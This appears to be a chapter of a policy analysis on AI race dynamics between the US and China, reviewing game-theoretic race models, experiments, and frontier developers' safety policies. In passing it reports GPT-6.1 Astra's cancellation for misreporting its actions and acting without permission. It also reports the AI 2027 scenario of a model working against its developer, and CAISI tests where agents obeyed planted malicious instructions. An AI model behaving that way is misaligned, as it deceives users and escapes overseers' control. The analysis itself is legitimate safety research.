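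The commitment problem therefore depends more on whether the lead is changing than on how large it is. A growing American lead gives China a reason to act early, a shrinking one gives the United States a reason to do so, and a steady one gives neither country much reason to act now rather than later. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants might be fairly safe once both countries were used to it. But the United States would first have to widen its lead from the three to nine months of late 2026, and China would see this happening. If AI began to speed up AI research, the lead would also keep growing past 24 months.

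## What race models say about the size of a lead and caution

A large lead may frighten the country behind, but it could also make the country in front more careful. A developer that is well ahead can spend months testing a system and still finish first. Game theorists have studied this since at least 2013 using simplified mathematical models of races. Some of their results conflict, mostly because the models make different assumptions about what the racers know and whether they can change course.

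### Racing to the precipice

The best-known race model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

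A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Its payoff is 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower prefers to lose if

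s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing first place, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. This is also the formula in the paper, and it gives these chances of disaster:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

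A lead of 1 in this table equals the whole advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. A real lead is converted into these units by dividing it by the time that complete safety would take. If that were 12 months, an American lead of three months would count as 0.25, and at an enmity of 0.5 the chance of disaster would be 50 percent. A six-month lead would remove the danger at the same enmity. But if complete safety took 36 months, even a nine-month lead would count as only 0.25. Nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, so the formula cannot be used to judge whether the present lead is big enough.

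The leader in this race uses its whole lead for safety because extra speed gains it nothing once victory is certain. Real companies can always use extra speed to win customers, so Δ/e is better read as the most caution a leader can take and still be sure of winning than as a forecast of its behavior.

The assumption that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster matters just as much. If the chance is only 10 percent, a follower that drops every precaution to overtake the leader can expect a value of 0.9. Losing is worth at most 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5, so the follower will gamble whenever gambling could win. The leader therefore has to stay ahead even of a follower with no precautions, which limits its safety level to s = Δ. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 0.1 × (1 − 0.4), or 6 percent, and with a lead of 0.1 it is 9 percent. A larger lead still allows more caution,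 but reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 no longer helps, because the follower would gamble at either level.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

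| µ | Teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win when skill matters a lot. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, which can easily occur between two strong teams.

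Extra teams usually raise the risk because they shrink the average gap between first and second place. The exception is in the last two rows, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. There the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

American and Chinese developers fall somewhere between the last two columns, because they can test each other's published models but can only guess at the unreleased ones.

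### Races that depend partly on luck

The stronger score always wins in the 2013 race, although research is full of lucky discoveries and dead ends. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and make the racers states. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 73 percent of the time if m is 10 and 99 percent of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e again.

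Luck changes how much a lead helps. The following table shows solutions to the model's equations for two states that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.5.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster without luck | Chance of disaster with luck (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% |

When luck affects who wins, a tie is less dangerous because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory and is less tempting. A small lead makes little difference, and a large one protects less well than it would without luck. At a lead of 0.4, the follower still wins about one race in five and takes much less care than the leader. Someone who thinks AI progress is unpredictable should therefore expect less benefit from widening the lead by a month or two than the 2013 formula suggests.

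More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. The first test went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the theory, but the United States also entered the war during those years, which would have made its government hurry anyway.

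Luck also complicates the finding about information. In one example, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When capabilities are public, a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners is pointless, but close rivals can also see how close they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy for part of the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was behind, and they blame publicity for the space race that followed Sputnik. They chose these cases to illustrate the argument, so the cases don't test it.

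Two extensions of the model are relevant to the American case for a lead. In the basic version, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. In the first extension, the loser's technology is dangerous too, so each side gets less protection from its own precautions and both take fewer. This seems closer to the situation in AI, because a company that finishes second will probably still switch on its own system a few months later. In the second extension, democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, which partly offsets its greater concern for safety.

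### Followers who gamble and followers who give up

A follower in these models chooses its precautions once. In economists' models of patent races, firms can usually watch each other and adjust. Work from the 1980s by Drew Fudenberg, Christopher Harris, John Vickers and others found that followers often become discouraged, because a firm that expects the leader to respond to every extra effort has little reason to keep spending unless it has a chance to leap ahead. A follower in AI has less reason to quit than a firm chasing a single patent, because it can earn money from the second-best AI model.

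In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race that involves both discouragement and shared danger. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster would hurt both states more than losing the race would.

In one race model, a state that is far behind waits, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A state that is behind but capable may gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing. It would take less risk if it caught up, because it could then deploy equally powerful technology that it understood better. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the follower is capable, but less dangerous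 when enmity is moderate or the follower is weak.

This conflicts with the 2013 result, in which a tie is always worst. The results differ because waiting has value here. Tied states can both expect to learn more, and each has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version, so neither is desperate. In the 2013 race nobody learns anything, and the only way to get ahead of an equal is by skimping on safety.

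China in late 2026 looks more like the capable follower than the distant one, since its best models work well and are only months behind. Whether it would gamble depends on how bad its leaders think an American victory would be. If they were desperate to prevent one, a moderate American lead could be more dangerous than a small one. A lead so large that China gave up would be safer, but the United States would have to pass through a moderate lead to reach it.

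Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, both use weaker versions or wait. A research result that lowered the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 could therefore lead to more disasters. Further improvements would reduce the danger, because the states would already be deploying their most powerful versions. The effect is less likely when enmity is high, since the states may then be using their riskiest technology anyway.

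### When a shared danger makes rivals slow down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that self-interest is not enough to stop a race, even when a disaster would ruin everyone. A country deciding whether to move first compares what it gets from being first with what it gets from being second. If the disaster is equally likely and equally bad either way, the expected harm is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

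The expected loss from a disaster no longer cancels out if a country's own choice changes the risk. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100. If its probability is 20 percent no matter who moves first, the expected loss is 20 either way and doesn't affect the choice. If waiting would lower the probability to 10 percent, it would reduce the expected loss by 10, which a government can weigh against the advantage of being first.

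*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind for two countries that can each race or observe a moratorium. A winner that raced avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. For two evenly matched countries, a joint moratorium is worth 1 − W/2 to each. Racing alone would be worth only 0.85 even if it made victory certain, so neither country would break the moratorium as long as W was below 0.3. Above 0.3, whether a country would break it depends on how much racing improves its chance of winning.

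Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how such restraint could last without a treaty. In the model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

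A firm's profits grow at rate α from its own progress and shrink at rate β from its rival's. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, they grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. In the simplest case, where the hazard λ is constant once the firms are past the safe level, joint restraint pays if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A firm whose rival will race regardless faces a harder choice, because slowing down alone means giving up (1 − g)α of growth. Below the first threshold, the firms race. Between the two thresholds, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above the second, racing constantly is no longer worthwhile, even against a rival that does. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Speeding up safety research to g = 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

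In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm has to give up its lead to get its rival to be cautious. When the firms hold back, the leader waits while the rival runs at full speed until it catches up, after which the rival keeps to the safe pace. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. The model describes firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

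Restraint is harder when a firm can hide its progress. If a new system stays secret until its release, a firm that stops holding back can build a lead before its rival responds. Between the two thresholds, the firms can then hold back only if the delay before the rival's response is short enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a related paper by the same two economists from earlier in the year, models a race in which each firm can stop only once and for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If news travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to notice and follow. The same can happen if they trust each other too little, even though each would rather stop if the other did. But faster detection does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait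 for the other to stop first.

Openness mostly makes rivals safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each firm can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, ignorance was safest. Teams there cannot respond to what they learn about each other's precautions, and they mainly learn from information about capabilities how close the race is. Governments and companies that will be watching each other for years are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though a final sprint to one decisive system would be more like the 2013 race.

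### Gan's three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds a numerical model of a race among three equal American labs, none of which starts with a lead. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how much of the rest to use for making its models more capable. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of all three.

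| | Compute for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the share that maximizes the labs' joint value. That value excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so a rule made in the public interest might be even stricter.

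Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer one more month must make the world before a lab will accept the delay. Under racing, the required reduction in total hazard is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, a lab demands a reduction of 8.25 percentage points. Under a rule shared by all labs, the required reduction is only 0.25 points, the cost of getting the benefits a month later.

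Of the 8-point difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The other 7.5 points come from competition for the prize, since a lab loses ground if it slows down alone but not if all three slow down together.

The prize has a large role partly because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, as the scenario required. The share of the added risk attributed to the prize also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab is already counting all the danger it adds, removing the prize closes only 39 percent, because the two causes reinforce each other.

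The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes most of the other inputs, including the growth of compute, the size of the prize and the discount rate. Together, the inputs describe a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which the common rule reduces to 3.8 percent. If the full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the labs choose the 50 percent share.

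The benefit of delay depends on how much safety research reduces risk. The baseline assumes that a year of research cuts the danger of any later system to 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan set this rate to match a judgment that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research had no effect, a slower race would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. The 6 percent figure therefore depends on safety researchers using the extra 51 months well.

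One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the rule would bring.

Gan finds that publishing everything could work as well as a common rule. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so none would gain by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would take into account the full danger it added. All three labs would voluntarily slow to the pace the rule would set. But real releases come late and leave things out, which restores some of the advantage of private research. Chinese companies publish the weights of finished models, which is far less than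 the full disclosure Gan describes. Gan's calculation also leaves out that American labs that published everything would be giving their findings to China.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six American companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord does not limit speed, so each lab would gain as much as before by going faster. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of compute it devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs would undo part of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. A common rule with the same safety share would lower the chance to 4.1 percent. Gan does not model how well audits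 work, so it remains unclear whether an auditor might catch a dangerous system before its release.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The most consistent finding is that racers take less care when winning matters more to them. This holds when winning matters more because of enmity, as in the 2013 race and both models of races between states, and when it matters more because of a larger commercial prize, as in Gan's model. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a partial exception. When a rival's progress hurts each firm more (a higher β), racing together becomes less profitable, and the hazard needed to sustain joint restraint falls. With g = 0.5 and α = 2, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. A more intense rivalry can therefore give both sides more to gain from joint restraint, provided each can see what the other is doing.

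More racers also usually mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put less of the total into safety and more into speed. In Gan's calculations, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The 2013 model allows an exception only when teams know nothing about their rivals, which isn't true of AI companies.

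Race models do not support a general rule that a bigger lead is safer. In the 2013 model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, though somewhat less reliably when luck matters. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a larger lead can make a capable follower reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found a similar tendency toward risk among human players who were behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may have to give up its lead to get its rival to slow down.

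The models also assume that followers don't copy the leader's progress, except in Gan's case of full publication. But Chinese developers have kept up partly by learning from American results. If a follower can copy, a leader that speeds up to gain room for caution may lose much of that room.

Where a lead allows more caution, what matters is the lead over the nearest rival. In the 2013 formula with more than two teams, Δ is the gap between first and second place. Suppose complete safety would take 12 months and an American company leads, with another American company two months behind and the best Chinese company nine months behind. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain complete safety if China were its only competitor. With the other American company in the race, it could maintain a safety level of only about 0.33, which leaves a 67 percent chance of disaster. American companies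 might mind losing to each other less than losing to China, and at an enmity of 0.2 the chance would be 17 percent. Widening the lead over China would not change either figure.

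## Whether rivalry makes developers less careful in practice

The evidence on whether people behave as race models predict comes from a few games played for small stakes and from what AI companies have done since 2025.

### An experiment with paired players

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which pairs of people ran imaginary companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them a step and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

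A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if every choice was unsafe. These rules made occasional unsafe choices very profitable. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a player in the 90 percent group who made one unsafe choice would win outright and face a 10 percent chance of a setback, so their expected earnings would be about 99 points. If both players always played safe, each would earn 59.

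The results supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had expected players to take more care when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They had also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured before the race, to predict unsafe choices.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had just played safe. Players who started the race with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

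The evidence that a lead makes people careful is much weaker. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). It also applied only when both players had just played safe. When the leader had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

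The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them. Every player also had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the recklessness came from competition. Unsafe development paid more in every round, and some players might have chosen it even without a rival.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about states. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin both countries. The players were individuals recruited online, 44 percent of them from South Africa, and they did not answer to generals or voters. They also saw exactly what their rival had done in the previous round, while American officials can only guess how carefully a Chinese developer tests an unreleased model. If governments do copy each other's recklessness, they will be copying what they believe their rival is doing, and that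 belief may be wrong.

### Role-playing the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on facilitators' experience running 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. The facilitators found that races tended to destabilize the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

These are the impressions of people who ran the games, and they had no games without a race for comparison. Most players came from the United States and Europe and were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The facilitators were not sure that confident players were more accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The games therefore show what Westerners expect Chinese leaders to do, which is useful for understanding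 the US government but is poor evidence of how Chinese leaders would act.

Over the years, players also arrived knowing more about AI risk, and the games came to focus more on the difficulties of racing and coordination. The facilitators welcomed this, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Someone who has read that races make people reckless may play recklessly because they expect that to happen in a race.

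### What companies say they will do about a careless rival

In 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The commitment did not depend on competitors being equally careful, though the company reserved the right to revise it if they did not keep to similar commitments. Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the leading developers do and one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

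Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, describes two situations in which the company promises to delay a model that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

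Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous case in race models. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. It may also argue that its AI model adds little to the danger other developers already create, but its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must then approve the decision.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its safeguards in a field such as hacking or biological weapons if another developer produces a system with dangerous abilities in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate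 criticism.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, similarly argues that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided comparable protection. This is a reason to do less when others do little, but the statement does not itself permit weaker safeguards.

None of these companies is known to have weakened the safeguards on a particular model because of a rival. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and OpenAI is not known to have made the announcement its clause requires. But Anthropic had already dropped its earlier promise because it expected that situation, so competition has changed at least one company's policy. The clauses refer to competitors and other developers and do not single out China.

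A rival's carelessness undermines a developer's own precautions against some dangers more than others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it, so safeguards on a second, equally capable model achieve little. Loss of control is different, because each system is a separate source of danger. If two developers' systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. The second system adds 9 percentage points, almost as much as the 10 it would add if the first didn't exist. A careless rival is therefore a reasonable excuse for relaxing some protections against misuse, but a poor one for releasing a system that its developer might not be able to control.

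### Releases that OpenAI held back

Developers sometimes hold models back despite the competition. OpenAI did so at least five times between July 2025 and September 2026. It delayed its open-weight model (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025) and postponed GPT-5.6 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). OpenAI described a third case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

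| Date | Model | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Open-weight model | More safety testing | Release in August 2025 |
| June to July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | US government's concerns about cybersecurity | Release after a delay of weeks |
| July 2026 | Internal model for long tasks | New failures that earlier tests had missed | Limited internal access again, with more monitoring |
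| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Release in September 2026 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | Cancellation |

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra attracted the most attention. Zeff's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did not always tell users honestly what it had done, and it would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the news broke just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The company would have liked to have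 a new model to show there.

Even so, OpenAI probably lost little from the cancellation, because it already had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work, so the decision was partly ordinary quality control. Altman had also just joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace, and releasing an unreliable model a few weeks later would have been embarrassing.

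OpenAI's August slowdown is better evidence that a company will accept a disadvantage for safety. After internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, so it slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. Anthropic did not do the same. A week later, it said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

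OpenAI released Astra about a month after announcing the slowdown. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safeguards against hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to The Stack, OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll warned that the new model was harder to monitor and urged developers to agree on shared limits to avoid races to the bottom. OpenAI had strengthened one kind of protection but released the model despite a known weakness in another. Counting delays would miss this kind of compromise, which may be the more common effect of competition.

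Some safety work also slows a developer down permanently. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute it needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to all of OpenAI's research, and research speed rose with the square root of compute, a year's work would take about 13 months. The extra month would matter to a company whose nearest competitor is a few weeks behind, but much less against a Chinese competitor that is three to nine months behind.

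### Safety work in China

By one count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations of their models. That is a poor record of disclosure, but the other ten may have tested their models without publishing the results. Chinese regulators require tests before a public release, although these mostly check for forbidden content.

In September 2025, CAISI published tests in which a common way of bypassing safeguards worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528 for 94 percent of malicious requests, against 8 percent for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason. However, R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so the results are weak evidence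 of what Chinese developers were doing by late 2026.

The results also do not show that rivalry made DeepSeek careless. Users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so its developer has less reason to spend money on refusals, whether or not it has rivals. DeepSeek also had far less compute than its American competitors, and might have used it to improve its models' abilities first even without competitive pressure.

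In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A reckless follower would not be expected to do this. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Leaving material out of the training data suits an open-weight model, because a user who removes the refusals does not get the missing knowledge back. Someone with the right data could still teach it to the model.

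Moonshot was behind the American companies and short of chips when it made this choice, so being behind does not always make a developer less careful. The choice may not have lost it much business, since few of its customers want a model that attacks computers. It is also a single exception to a generally weaker Chinese record, and showing whether that record is improving would require regular tests of new Chinese models by the same method.

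### Whether the pressure comes from China

The pace of American releases suggests that the companies are mostly reacting to one another. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026 and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A company that only had to stay ahead of China could have waited longer between releases. The press also described Anthropic's February policy change as a response to an American competitor, as in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

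OpenAI slowed Astra about three weeks after Kimi K3 caused alarm in Washington, which is hard to explain if fear of China decides how careful OpenAI is. Tests had by then shown that K3 was well behind the American models at hacking, which may have reassured OpenAI about China but would not have eased the pressure from Anthropic and Google.

China influences developers more through the government. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed its change of policy on "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Opponents of regulation had warned for years that regulation would help China, and to the extent that they succeeded, they helped prevent rules that would also have bound Anthropic's American competitors. The administration has not followed this reasoning consistently, since its own concerns delayed GPT-5.6. China probably matters most directly in military AI. The Pentagon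 has no American competitor, so when Hegseth accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, he must have been thinking of foreign competitors.

A Chinese developer could also affect Anthropic's promises directly. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' caution, but only if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research is careful. If OpenAI and Google were careful but Moonshot was not, the promise would no longer apply, provided Moonshot had such a model or would soon have one. An American company that delays a release by a month has to worry mainly about other American companies, but one that delays by a year also has to worry about China.

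## Using a lead to slow down

Some people want a larger American lead so that the United States can slow down and make its AI safe without being overtaken. This plan depends on how fast China moves in the meantime and whether the United States actually slows down.

### A lead as time for safety

Dario Amodei described the idea in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. Amodei thought the United States could get ahead either by accelerating or by holding China back. Accelerating leaves less time to be careful, so he preferred export controls, which would create "a larger buffer". He admitted that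 the plan might be futile.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from the same year by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, depicts this choice. An American company finds evidence that its best model is working against it, while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on and people lose control of AI. In the other, it shuts the model down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. The two-month lead is not enough for this, and the company stays ahead by using the compute of its American rivals, which the government hands over. Kokotajlo and his colleagues finished the racing ending first, as the outcome they found plausible, and then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful one.

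*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety plans by how much time politics allows. With strong international cooperation, developers might have ten years. If only the US government is willing, it might secure one to three years. If only the leading company is willing, it has its own lead of two to nine months. If the company's leaders are mostly unwilling too, a small internal team does what it can with limited compute. The American lead over China in late 2026, roughly three to nine months, looks closer to the company's lead than to the one to three years the government might secure. But the leader can slow down for longer than the length of its lead if the follower progresses more slowly.

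### How long a lead lasts

Let a month of progress be what the leader achieves in a month at full speed. If the leader is D months of progress ahead and moves at pace p, and the follower moves at a faster pace q, the follower catches up after

D ÷ (q − p)

months. Suppose D is 6. If the follower moves at the leader's full speed (q = 1) and the leader slows to half speed (p = 0.5), the lead lasts 12 months. But Parrack's estimate that a leading American developer's compute makes its research 1.9 times as fast implies that the follower's pace is only 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.53.

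| Leader's pace | Time to catch up if q = 1 | Time to catch up if q = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 0.25 | 8 months | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 200 months |
| 0.75 | 24 months | Never |

At any pace of 0.53 or more, the leader keeps its whole lead against the slower follower.

What matters for safety is how much later a dangerous level of ability arrives. If that level is M months away at full speed, the follower will reach it in (M + D) ÷ q months. A leader willing to use up its entire lead can arrive just before then, so the most time it can gain is

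(M + D) ÷ q − M

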